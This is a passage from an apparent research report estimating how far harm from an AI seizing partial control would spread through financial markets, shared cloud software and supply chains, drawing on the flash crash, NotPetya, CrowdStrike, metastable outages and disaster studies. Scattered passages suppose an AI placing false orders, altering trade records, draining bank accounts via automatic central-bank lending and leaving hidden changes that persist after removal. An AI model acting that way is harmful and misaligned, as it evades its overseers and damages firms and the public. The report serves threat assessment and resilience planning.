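The flash crash reversed by itself because the missing buyers still had their money. They had stepped back because prices were moving too fast to trust. The first of them returned after five seconds, and most of the others within 15 minutes. Few firms had borrowed so much that a fall lasting minutes would ruin them. If prices had stayed down overnight, lenders would have begun demanding more collateral, and the crash might have turned into a fire sale.

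In the gilt market, waiting would have made things worse, since each day of low prices forced more sales. Prices recovered partly because the Bank of England, which can create unlimited sterling, bought gilts, and partly because the government dropped most of the tax cuts in October.

Knight's losses were lasting but hardly spread to other firms. They would probably have spread further if Knight had owed large sums to firms that were short of capital. A contained episode in finance could therefore end in any of these ways, and the number of false orders an AI placed would only roughly indicate which. It would matter more whether other firms had borrowed heavily against the same assets and whether anyone could still afford to buy.

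### Why dense links absorb small shocks and spread large ones

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, used a version of the Eisenberg–Noe model and found that whether banks are safer with many links or few depends on the size of the shock.

How many banks a loss brings down depends on how the banks are linked. Suppose ten banks each have capital of 10, and another bank fails, leaving a loss of 55. If the ten banks form a chain in which each has lent to the one before it, the first loses its 10 and passes on 45, the second loses its 10 and passes on 35, and so on. Five banks fail and the sixth loses half its capital. If the failed bank instead owes the same amount to all ten, each loses 5.5 and they all survive.

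Now suppose the loss is 150, more than the capital of all ten banks together. If all ten share the loss equally, each loses 15 and fails. If instead the banks form two unlinked groups of five, and the failed bank owed money to only one group, that group fails and the other loses nothing. (The rest of the loss falls on depositors and other outside lenders.) Sharing helps as long as the banks have enough capital to absorb the loss, but beyond that point the links bring down banks that would otherwise have survived.

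This result helps to explain why a financial system can survive many small failures and then collapse in a large one, so a good record is weak evidence of safety. It also means that a seizure that would be harmless one year could be disastrous in a later one, if losses had used up the banks' capital by then. However, the model covers only unpaid debts between banks of similar size. Banks with no debts to each other may hold the same bonds, so separating them into groups would not protect them from a fire sale like the one in 2022.

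### AI in financial markets

Official bodies have started to ask whether AI could make market shocks larger or more frequent. They worry mainly about firms using AI as intended, not about an AI seizing resources. Their work is still relevant to how far the effects of a seizure would spread, because other firms' programs would react to it.

The most common concern is that many firms will rely on similar models. *Financial Stability in Focus* (Bank of England Financial Policy Committee, 2025) warns that these firms could take similar positions and then all sell together in a crisis, a common-mode failure that would set off a fire sale. It also raises the possibility that a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the largest economies, listed the same correlation between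 firms as a main vulnerability in 2024. Its October 2025 follow-up reported that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI.

There is little evidence that this is already happening. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that exchange-traded funds run by AI replaced their holdings about once a month, whereas other actively managed funds took more than a year. That suggests AI-run funds trade faster, but not necessarily in the same direction as one another. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, only 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions, but AI agents have improved a great deal in the two years since.

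Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that AI could make crises unfold faster. In a crisis, each bank must decide whether to stay in the market or run, and its best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. AI can make that decision very quickly. A small scare may pass unnoticed if the programs all choose to stay, but if they all choose to run, a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours. AI might therefore make small crises rarer and large ones worse, which would be hard to detect from a few quiet years.

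Experiments with AI trading agents have produced mixed results. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic laboratory studies of herding with large language models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information and followed the crowd less than people had. But models explicitly told to maximize profit could be led to herd when herding was profitable. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market of agents that learned by trial and error. The agents learned to avoid competing with one another, without communicating, and the market became less liquid, meaning that a sale of a given size moved the price further.

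The herding result is only partly reassuring about panics. The flash crash did not require anyone to follow the crowd, and the LDI funds sold gilts because their lenders demanded collateral. A more rational trader in the same position would also have had to sell. The collusion result may be more relevant to a seizure, because large sales move prices more in a less liquid market, but it comes from a simulation with no borrowing and no real money.

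### Circuit breakers, cancelled trades and central banks

Exchanges and central banks can interrupt a financial cascade in ways that grid operators can't. An exchange can stop trading or cancel completed trades, and a central bank can create money.

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far. Kirilenko and colleagues explain how the one in Chicago worked in 2010. It halted trading when a run of automatic sell orders was about to push the E-mini beyond a set range. For five seconds traders could place, change or cancel orders, but not trade. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does each morning. The halt gave buyers time to arrive, and the auction matched them with sellers at a single price.

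Later that month the SEC was working with the exchanges on similar pauses for individual shares. Trading halts have had mixed results. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds, and the halts made it harder to work out what the funds were worth. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and dropped it within a week, after it had twice closed the market for the day. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the halt and so triggered it sooner.

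In 2010, each firm that paused its own trading systems acted sensibly, but together they removed the buyers from hundreds of shares. The E-mini pause worked better, partly because it stopped buyers and sellers at the same moment. Even a good circuit breaker only gives traders time, which is enough when buyers have the money and need a moment to think. It would not have helped the LDI funds, which would still have owed their lenders when the market reopened.

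Cancelling trades comes closer to undoing the damage, and it could be very useful after a seizure, when many of the trades would be unauthorised. In 2010 it protected people who had sold shares for a penny, but not those who had sold at half price, because the exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60% away from the earlier price. After Knight's error, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks.

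The prospect of trades being cancelled can also drive buyers away. A firm that buys shares in a crash and sells them a minute later has no risk left. If the exchange then cancels only the purchase, the firm owes shares it does not have. Some firms gave this as a reason for withdrawing from the market in 2010. A clear rule on cancellations, announced in advance, reduces the problem, but exchanges would find the rule harder to apply if an AI had altered the records of who placed which order.

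Central-bank lending is the strongest of these barriers against a shortage of cash. In the payment example, if 40 of A's money is stuck, the central bank can lend B the 10 it lacks, so C receives its 80 on time. B repays the loan when A's money arrives. But if A has lost the 40, the same loan only postpones B's failure, because B owes more than it has. The central bank therefore has to know whether the money is delayed or lost, and it might not know if the seizure corrupted the records.

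Central bank support also has to reach the firms that need the money. Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds could not borrow directly from the Bank of England in 2022, which is one reason the Bank bought gilts instead. In January 2025 the Bank opened a facility through which it can lend to pension schemes, insurers and LDI funds when the gilt market is in severe trouble.

A central bank may also act too slowly. The Bank acted five days after the tax announcement, whereas the flash crash went from the first sale to the low point in under 14 minutes. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that authorities prepare lending that starts automatically in a crisis and use their own AI to keep up. Automatic lending would be faster, but it would also let an AI that controlled a bank's accounts draw on public money before anyone had checked the request. Any loan also has to go through a payment system, so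 it would be of little use if the banks had frozen theirs.

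## How faults in shared software disable many organisations at once

A hospital, an airline and a court that never deal with one another may still use the same email service, so a fault in that service can stop work at all three at once. This is a common-mode failure rather than a cascade, because each organisation fails due to a shared supplier and not due to another organisation's failure. Rahul Madduluri worries that AI agents could cause this kind of failure by compromising a few widely used software suppliers.

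Suppose ten hospitals in a region each run their own records system, and each system has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in a hundred billion billion. If the hospitals all rent one system with the same 1% chance of failure, the chance that all ten fail together is 1%. The average number of hospitals affected each year is the same either way, but with a shared system they all fail at once. A large supplier may well be more reliable than a hospital's own technicians, so each hospital has a good reason to choose it, even though sharing leaves the region with a small chance of losing all ten hospitals' records systems together.

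Many organisations have made that choice. Amazon Web Services (AWS) held about 30% of the cloud computing market in late 2025 and Microsoft's Azure about 20%, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained*. Microsoft has more than 450 million paid commercial subscriptions to Microsoft 365, its package of email and office software, according to Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours*. Suppliers also depend on one another. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that when Microsoft 365 failed in November 2026, the tools that connect OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to it returned errors.

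### CrowdStrike and NotPetya

CrowdStrike sells security software that detects intruders on the computers of large organisations. On 19 July 2024 it sent a faulty update to Windows machines and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the update had crashed 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the crashed devices belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres.

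Withdrawing the update protected only the machines that had not yet installed it. The others crashed again whenever they started, often before they could download a correction. Technicians had to start many of them in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file by hand, sometimes after looking up a recovery key for an encrypted disk. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

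The failure started a cascade at Delta Air Lines, although the crashes themselves did not spread from machine to machine. Delta's crew-scheduling software could not keep up with the number of changes it had to process, and the airline cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

From the start, the NotPetya attack of June 2017 spread both through a shared supplier and by cascade. Attackers, whom the US and British governments identified as Russian military hackers, hid destructive code in an update to an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used. Inside each company, the code copied itself from machine to machine without further instructions and scrambled data beyond recovery. The attackers were aiming at Ukraine, but the code also spread abroad through the networks of multinational companies with offices there.

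One of those companies was Maersk, the Danish shipping line. Its chairman said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. They were lucky to manage it so quickly. The code had wiped every server that recorded who could use Maersk's network, except one in Ghana that a power cut had already taken offline. Maersk put its own losses at $250 million to $300 million, and the White House put the worldwide total at about $10 billion. Customers of the affected companies suffered too.

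NotPetya is probably the closest precedent for a contained episode whose damage continues without further action by whoever caused it. Once the code was spreading inside a company, catching the attackers would not have saved its computers.

### Why removing the trigger may not restore service

A crashed or erased machine stays broken until somebody repairs it, but an online service can stay down even when all its machines work. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes systems that stay broken after the trigger is gone because their own reaction to it keeps them overloaded.

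A burst of traffic or the loss of some servers can leave the servers with more requests than they can handle, so a queue forms. The programs that sent the requests wait a few seconds, give up and send them again. This is sensible when a message is occasionally lost, but during an overload it adds repeated requests to the new ones. The servers may also spend time on queued requests whose senders have already given up. The queue grows, more requests time out, and the retries can keep the servers overloaded even after the burst ends or the lost servers return.

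For example, suppose a group of servers can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. A program that gets no answer within five seconds tries again, at most twice, so a request that keeps failing is sent three times. If a fault halves the servers' capacity for two seconds, a queue of 60 requests builds up. Everyone still gets an answer in time, and after the fault ends, the servers have enough spare capacity to shorten the queue by 20 requests a second, clearing it in three seconds. But if the fault lasts several minutes, the queue gets so long that every request times out. The 80 new requests a second then become 240 attempts a second.

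| Stage | New requests per second | Attempts per second | Capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal service | 80 | 80 | 100 | Everyone gets an answer |
| Fault lasting several minutes | 80 | Rising to 240 | 50 | Requests time out |
| Fault repaired | 80 | 240 | 100 | Still overloaded |
| Operators turn away half of new requests | 40 | 120 | 100 | Still overloaded |
| Operators turn away three-quarters | 20 | 60 | 100 | Queue shrinks |
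| Queue gone, full demand back | 80 | 80 | 100 | Everyone gets an answer |

Repairing the fault restores all the capacity and none of the service. Turning away half the users doesn't work either, even though the remaining 40 requests a second would normally be an easy load. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a formula for how low demand must be for a service to recover by itself from any temporary trigger:

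safe demand = normal capacity ÷ maximum amplification

Here the maximum amplification is three, so the safe level is about 33 requests a second. Operators can cut demand below that level, clear the queue, and then let everyone back. They could instead switch off the retries, which would leave 80 attempts a second against a capacity of 100, or add servers until capacity exceeded 240.

Few operators would keep demand at 33 all the time, because they would be paying for three times as many servers as they usually needed. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache (a store of recent answers) deals with 90% of requests, the same database can support 3,000. This saves a lot of money, but if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

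An overload can also sustain itself without retries. At Twitter, a test of peak load on a busy day made queues grow, which filled the servers' memory. The servers then spent more time clearing memory and less time answering requests, so their capacity fell and the queues grew further without any extra demand.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found about 20 probable metastable failures at companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, though they sometimes had to judge from very brief descriptions. At least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages over a decade were of this type. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and engineers recovered from more than half by directly reducing the load. The outages most often lasted between 4 and 10 hours, and one lasted over three days. These durations probably overstate the typical case, since companies rarely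 publish reports on outages that end in minutes. They still make it plausible that an AI with control for a few minutes could cause an outage of several hours, provided the service was already running above its safe level.

Engineers would ideally find such weaknesses by testing, but there are too many combinations of load, settings and faults to try them all. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues consider such testing infeasible unless something first narrows the combinations.

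### AWS, October 2025

One example is the AWS outage that began late on 19 October 2025, which the company described in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services rely on. At 23:48 Pacific time, two copies of a program that maintains internet addresses interfered with each other, and one deleted the addresses for DynamoDB in northern Virginia. New connections to the database there then failed. Engineers had restored the addresses by 02:25.

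By then AWS was also having trouble starting new virtual machines, which it rents out and runs on its physical servers. A management program holds a short lease on each server, which it has to renew regularly, and it cannot start a new virtual machine on a server without a lease. Many leases had run out while DynamoDB was unreachable. When the database came back, the program went into what AWS called "congestive collapse": it tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out, and each one went back into the queue.

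The engineers had no established procedure for it. After trying several other remedies, at 04:14 they began to limit incoming work and restart the machines that ran the program, which emptied its queues. All the leases were back by 05:28. Another backlog then built up in the system that connects new virtual machines to the network. Automatic health checks tested some machines before their connections were ready, marked them as faulty and removed them, then put them back when a later check succeeded. This took healthy capacity out of service until engineers turned off the automatic removal at 09:36.

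The disruption ended at 14:20, almost 12 hours after engineers fixed the trigger. Virtual machines that were already running kept working throughout, so customers who did not need new ones were much less affected. But the harm reached beyond Virginia, because some sign-in methods and database queries elsewhere in the world depended on a service there.

### Microsoft, November 2026

Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 began in its gateway, the servers through which people reach many Microsoft 365 services. Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna blamed three factors in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026) reproduces in full. A fix released in July contained a defect that could freeze a server under certain loads. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service after an unrelated problem the day before. About 15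 hours before the outage, the chat and meeting service Teams had also switched to this gateway from another one, a routine precaution that added load.

Servers started to freeze at the busiest time of the American day. Microsoft's systems moved users from the frozen servers to working ones, which made those more likely to freeze too, much as current shifted from a failed power line can overload neighbouring lines. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. If all the traffic had moved to the remaining fifth, each would have carried five times its normal load.

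This was a common-mode failure for the customers but a cascade inside Microsoft, where it spread so far partly because all the servers had the same defect.

Microsoft first blamed the outage on elevated load, then concluded that traffic had not risen and that servers were missing. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) dates this correction to 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage. The mistake is understandable, since a real surge in traffic would have made the remaining servers just as busy.

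Restarting servers did not help at first, because waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they came back and they froze again. Mail servers outside Microsoft added to the backlog by repeatedly resending undelivered messages. Engineers eventually wrote a fix, took servers out of service in large groups to apply it and restart them, and let traffic back slowly. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). This outage is a less clear example of metastable failure than the one at AWS, because the defect was still present while the servers were failing to recover.

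The July defect had been on servers around the world for more than three months without doing visible harm. If an intruder had made such a change, removing the intruder in August would not have prevented the outage in November. Containing a partial seizure therefore includes finding what the AI altered, and the fact that a system seems to work normally is weak evidence that the AI altered nothing.

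IBTimes Australia also reports an Anderson Economic Group estimate that the outage cost about $7 billion. Such estimates are rough, because some of the lost work gets done a day later. The estimates for this outage, CrowdStrike and NotPetya total about $22 billion, or roughly 2% of Carlsmith's trillion dollars.

### The US ground stop

A day after Microsoft's outage began, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide after its telecommunications network became unstable at about 15:30 Eastern time on 13 November. In an update two days later, the FAA said the network had begun receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, more than its ageing equipment could handle. Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained* reports that the instability spread to 17 of the 22 centres that control high-altitude traffic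 and disrupted radio and radar feeds. The FAA identified two possible sources of the connection attempts, a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas where a contractor had been doing maintenance.

This may not have been another metastable failure, although the repeated attempts look like retries. A faulty device that keeps sending would produce the same flood, and disconnecting it would end the problem.

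The FAA issued the stop at about 15:54 and lifted it at 20:15. It counted 12,462 cancelled flights that day but said that the stop did not cause all of them. The tracking company FlightAware counted 9,132, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday*. Aircraft and crews were still out of position after the airspace reopened, and on Sunday, two days later, airlines cancelled or delayed more than 11,500 flights.

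The investigations point to causes other than AI, which some suspected because the two large outages coincided. Microsoft ruled out both a cyberattack and AI tools as causes. The FAA found no evidence of a cyberattack, although its findings are preliminary. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reports that the FAA had recently begun to introduce an AI-enhanced traffic management tool, whose maker denied any connection with the stop. The maker has an obvious interest in denying it, but the denial is consistent with the FAA's account of a flood of traffic on its own network. The investigations also found no common cause, since Microsoft's problem came from its own gateway software. IBTimes Australia lists further problems that November at AWS, United Airlines and Chase, the consumer bank of JPMorgan.

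### How well the defences worked

Segmentation, or dividing a system so that a fault stays in one part, had mixed results. Microsoft had split its gateway into thousands of units with barriers between them, but a separate problem stopped the barriers from working. A second gateway, built differently, helped more. Teams could move back to it, and Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage, whereas Exchange Online, the email service, had no alternative. But Teams' earlier move to the main gateway had added to the load there, so a spare route can also contribute to a failure. Microsoft now plans smaller failure zones and a different response when Teams has to switch gateways, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

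Maersk's network had too few internal barriers to stop NotPetya. The server in Ghana survived because it happened to be disconnected. Organisations can get the same protection deliberately by keeping a copy of essential records offline, where neither an intruder nor a faulty update can reach it.

Staged updates go to a few machines first and to the rest only if those keep working. CrowdStrike did not stage the kind of update that failed in 2024, though it has since started to. Staging would very likely have limited the damage, because the fault crashed machines almost immediately. Staging works poorly against faults that take longer to appear. Microsoft's July change, for example, passed a staged release that lasted several weeks. The defect appeared only under particular loads, and Microsoft's load tests had mostly used weaker machines that were less prone to it. By November the change was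 too old for the normal tools to reverse quickly.

Load limits were the most reliable way to end a metastable failure, and they ended the collapse at AWS. They are unpleasant to use because operators must refuse customers who could in principle get service. AWS was still refusing some requests hours after it had recovered the leases. Operators also need to know how far to cut the load. If they cut it to half when the safe level is a third, they turn users away without ending the failure.

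Retries are harder to limit when they come from other people's machines. Microsoft could restrict traffic at its own gateway but could not stop the world's mail servers from retrying. It would not entirely have wanted to, because persistent retries also get delayed email delivered. During the outage it extended the retry period from 24 to 48 hours, and it found no permanently lost business messages.

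Manual fallback did the most to protect people, but it greatly reduced how much work got done. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA stopped departures, and controllers and pilots landed them all safely using the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked. Almost no new flights took off. In Britain, hospital staff switched to paper records during Microsoft's outage, but hospitals cancelled some operations, and the outage disrupted urgent referrals, including some for cancer. Maersk's chairman said its staff had kept cargo moving by hand in 2017 with only a 20% drop in volume. Few organisations could count on doing so well for ten days, particularly if the people who remember the manual procedure have retired.

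## How a stoppage spreads through supply chains

When a factory stops, its customers may run out of what it makes, and its suppliers lose its orders. Both effects take time, because most firms hold some stock of what they buy. Supply chains are therefore more loosely coupled than power grids or stock exchanges, and failures usually move through them over days or months.

Suppose a foundry supplies a gearbox maker, which supplies a tractor plant, which supplies a dealer, and each buyer holds five days' stock. If the foundry stops for 12 days, the gearbox maker runs on its stock for five days and then stops for seven. The tractor plant stops for two days, and the dealer never runs out. A four-day stoppage at the foundry would have stopped nobody else. But if each buyer had held only one day's stock, the 12-day stoppage would have stopped the gearbox maker for 11 days and the tractor plant for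 10, and left the dealer without tractors for 9.

After a stoppage uses up the stocks, the foundry has to make more than usual to refill them. Until it has done so, even a short second stoppage would spread.

Upstream suppliers are protected mainly by their cash. A firm that sells scrap iron to the foundry goes 12 days without that income but still has to pay wages and rent. A small supplier with one large customer may have little cash and nobody else to sell to.

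The six-hour freeze in the payment example would barely affect the tractor chain. The food warehouse is more exposed because fresh food spoils quickly. For most goods, the length of the stoppage matters far more than the length of the AI's control, and the stoppage can last much longer.

### Hulten's rule

The economist Charles Hulten published a simple rule in 1978 for how much trouble in one industry costs the whole economy:

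fall in GDP ≈ (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × fall in the industry's productivity

Productivity here means how much the industry produces from given inputs. If an industry's sales equal 2% of GDP and its productivity falls by 10%, GDP falls by 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2%.

Baqaee (2025) explains in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* that the rule holds for small shocks in a perfectly competitive economy, however complicated its supply chains are. In such an economy, the price of a good equals what a little more of it is worth to every buyer, so sales already reflect the good's importance.

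Sales to other firms count too, so an industry that supplies many others has a large weight. When industries vary independently, their ups and downs largely cancel out. If 100 equal industries each vary by about 10% a year, their total varies by only about 1% (10% divided by the square root of 100). But if one of them supplies the other 99, a bad year for that supplier hurts them all, and the losses add up instead of canceling out. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, credits a 2012 paper by Acemoglu and colleagues with showing that shocks to such central suppliers can have a large effect on total output.

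*Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks, and the Impact of Globalization* (2025) interprets Hulten's rule as a long-run result that applies once workers and other resources have moved to where the economy needs them. In the first weeks of a stoppage, they have hardly moved, so the rule can understate the loss. If a carmaker needs a £5 part that only one firm makes, each missing part holds up a car worth perhaps £25,000, but the rule weights the part by its £5 price. The rule can also overstate the loss, because it gives only an upper limit when another producer makes the same good at the same price.

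### Why losses grow when an input is hard to replace

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extended the rule to large shocks. When buyers can't do without a scarce input, its price rises by a larger percentage than its quantity falls. Spending on it then rises as a share of GDP, so each further percentage point of lost production reduces GDP by more than the last.

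Baqaee and Farhi's main example is oil. According to Baqaee, oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, after an embargo, cuts by oil-producing countries and the Iranian Revolution. A shock of a given size therefore did about four times as much damage in 1980 as it would have in 1972. Using the 1972 share for the whole period understates the loss. The average of the two shares is about 5%, two and a half times the 1972 figure, and Baqaee and Farhi found that allowing for the change almost tripled the estimated impact of the oil shocks. If scarcity raised the share of the industry described above from 2% to 8%, the same 10% loss would reduce GDP by about 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

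*Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) describes another way for losses to exceed what Hulten's rule predicts. In its model, firms cannot adjust immediately, and a fall in production can start a cascade of defaults among firms that trade with one another. Prices adjust in the medium run, and the rule holds again in the long run. The result is theoretical, so it shows that such a cascade is possible but not how often one happens.

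### What happened after natural disasters

Natural disasters let economists measure how far a stoppage spreads, because whether a disaster hits a company does not depend on how well the company is doing. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, studied 41 US disasters, each of which did more than $1 billion of damage in under 30 days. They worked out who supplied whom from the reports of listed American companies, which must name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales. They left out suppliers within 300 miles of their customers, since one disaster might hit both.

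Sales growth at the affected suppliers fell in the quarter after the disaster. At their customers, it fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, mostly three to five quarters after the disaster. Inventories may explain part of that delay. This drop is surprisingly large given that the suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' costs. It appeared only when the supplier made something specialised, as measured by its research spending, its patents or the kind of goods its industry sold.

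For every dollar of sales the suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40. The customers' other suppliers suffered too, presumably because a firm that is missing one part needs fewer of the rest. Sales did not later rise above normal to make up the difference, so most of the loss seems to have been permanent.

Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, traced the effects of Japan's March 2011 earthquake and tsunami through a much more complete network of almost all Japanese firms with more than five employees. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output, so the 2.2-percentage-point fall in their growth would by itself have taken about 0.1 point off national growth.

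Carvalho and colleagues found that the harm spread to both customers and suppliers, including indirect ones. Sales growth fell by 3.8 percentage points at customers of firms in the disaster area and by 3.1 points at those firms' suppliers. It fell by 2.8 points at the customers' customers and 2.1 points at the suppliers' suppliers. Using a model fitted to these data, they estimated that the disaster reduced Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 points in the following year. The estimate would have been 0.21 points if firms in the disaster area had no trading links outside it, so the links more than doubled the estimated damage.

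Simulations of the same earthquake give far larger figures. Inoue and Todo estimated in 2019 that the direct production loss was about 100 billion yen, or 0.02% of GDP, and that its spread through supply chains caused a further loss of 11 trillion yen elsewhere, or 2.3% of GDP. Their companion paper, *Propagation of negative shocks across nation-wide firm networks* (2019), found that the structure of the network strongly affects how fast a shock spreads and how much output is eventually lost. When they replaced the real network with a random one, the spread was quite small.

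The 2.3% figure is probably too high. Japan's growth fell by only about 0.43 points that year, so something else would have had to offset most of a loss that large. The simulated firms could turn only to their existing suppliers, but Carvalho and colleagues found that real firms with partners in the disaster area tended to form new trading relationships. Economists do agree that most of the harm occurred outside the area the earthquake hit.

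### NotPetya's effect on customers

The NotPetya attack of 2017 is closer to a partial seizure, because it stopped firms by disabling their computers and left their factories intact. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023) found in *Pirates without borders* that losses among customers of the firms it hit were about four times the losses of those firms.

In an earlier version of the study, Crosignani and colleagues identified eight listed companies that NotPetya had hit directly, including Maersk, FedEx and the drug maker Merck. Many halted operations for three to four weeks, and together the eight reported losses of $1.8 billion. The researchers compared 233 of the companies' customers with other firms of similar size in the same industry and country. The customers' annual profits fell by an amount equal to 1.3% of their assets, about a quarter of what a typical firm in the sample earned.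 The lost profits came to $7.3 billion by a conservative estimate.

Customers' losses depended heavily on how many alternative suppliers they had. Those with one to four suppliers in the same industry as the disrupted firm lost profit equal to 2.9% of their assets, while those with five or more had no measurable loss.

Unlike the Japanese earthquake, NotPetya had no statistically significant effect on the suppliers of the firms it hit, or on the customers of those firms' customers. One reason may be that it destroyed no factories. Suppliers could still deliver, or sell to others, during a stoppage of a few weeks. The study also used annual accounts, which could hide a bad month followed by a good one. Still, it suggests that a cyberattack can seriously harm the direct customers of the firms it hits without the harm spreading further.

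### The Suez Canal, March 2021

On 23 March 2021, the *Ever Given*, a 400-metre container ship, ran aground across the Suez Canal and blocked it for six days. About 12% of world trade normally passes through the canal. Lloyd's List, a shipping journal, estimated that the blockage held up $9.6 billion of goods a day, or nearly $58 billion in all.

That figure is the value of the delayed goods. The delay itself cost much less, since nearly all of the goods eventually arrived. Salvage crews freed the ship on 29 March, when more than 400 others were waiting, and the last of those had passed through by 3 April. The alternative was to sail around Africa, which takes roughly ten days longer. Waiting was quicker for most ships, but shipping companies had to choose before they knew how long the blockage would last.

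The *Ever Given*'s own cargo waited much longer. The accident blocked the canal for only six days, but the canal authority kept the ship until 7 July while it negotiated compensation with the owner. This delayed some 18,000 containers by more than three months.

### Jaguar Land Rover, September 2025

In late August 2025 criminals attacked the computers of the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* reports that JLR halted production at its UK factories for five weeks from 1 September and did not expect a full recovery until January 2026.

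The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates cyber events, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It found that the attack affected more than 5,000 British organisations, according to Wells (2025) in Reinsurance News. The estimate includes lost business at JLR and its suppliers and the cost of responding to the attack and rebuilding computer systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. It excludes any ransom. The cost could be higher if the attack seriously affected operational technology, according to ITPro's *Former NCSC head says the Jaguar Land Rover attack*.

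JLR bore over half the cost, so the others lost less than £950 million between them, or under £190,000 each on average. A loss of that size could ruin a small parts maker. But together the others lost less than £1 for every £1 that JLR lost, compared with £4 for every £1 in the NotPetya attack.

The likely reason is that JLR is at the end of the chain. Other factories don't need its cars to make their own products, so most of the harm went upstream, to suppliers that had lost their orders. A firm that makes seats for one model cannot sell them to another carmaker. This may be why JLR's suppliers suffered when the suppliers of firms hit by NotPetya did not.

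The cost was about $2.5 billion, above the $1.4 billion limit of the Playbook's lowest grade, so an AI that did the same would cause a Bounded loss of control. It was still less than 0.1% of Britain's annual GDP. Supply disruptions have done far more damage when they struck many places at once. *Building an alliance to map global supply networks* (Pichler, 2023) cites an estimate that supply disruptions cost the world about $1.9 trillion in 2021, or 2% of its GDP. That exceeds the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise, but it resulted from a worldwide pandemic and its aftermath, and no single stoppage described here cost nearly as much.

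### Do supply chains recover?

Firms are often good at finding substitutes. In February 1997 a fire destroyed the factory that made an essential brake part for Toyota, which had to halt production. Other firms improvised ways to make the part, and most of Toyota's plants were running again within about a week. NotPetya's effects on the customers of the firms it hit were larger and lasted longer, but Crosignani and colleagues found that those customers did not cut jobs or investment relative to similar firms.

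Both examples involve wealthy, influential companies. Barrot and Sauvagnat, like Crosignani and colleagues, mainly studied listed companies, which can usually borrow. Small suppliers are the most likely to fail in a long stoppage, and these studies provide little evidence about them.

When a firm does close, its trading partners suffer. In a separate analysis of firms in the Japanese disaster area that went out of business, Carvalho and colleagues found that sales growth fell at firms up to three steps down the supply chain. According to Baqaee, losing 1% of its suppliers raised a Belgian manufacturer's unit costs by about 0.3%, and the effect was still present three years later.

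However, firms gain and lose suppliers all the time. Baqaee reports that Belgian firms add more suppliers each year than they drop, measured by spending, and that this turnover could explain about half of the country's productivity growth between 2002 and 2018. A wave of bankruptcies would do lasting damage mainly if new firms could not replace the old ones, for example because only a few people knew how to make the product.

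A firm that survives a stoppage can still lose customers. Within six months of the NotPetya cyberattack, affected customers had formed 13% to 15% more new relationships with alternative suppliers than similar firms had. The following year, they were more likely to drop the supplier that had been disrupted. These changes hurt the disrupted suppliers but made their customers safer.

A stoppage of a few days seems to cause mostly reversible damage. One lasting several weeks causes losses that firms don't fully make up, and some of those may last for years if suppliers close. There is only weak evidence, mostly from models, that bankruptcies then spread widely enough to become a cascade of their own.

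### Stocks, second suppliers and emergency credit

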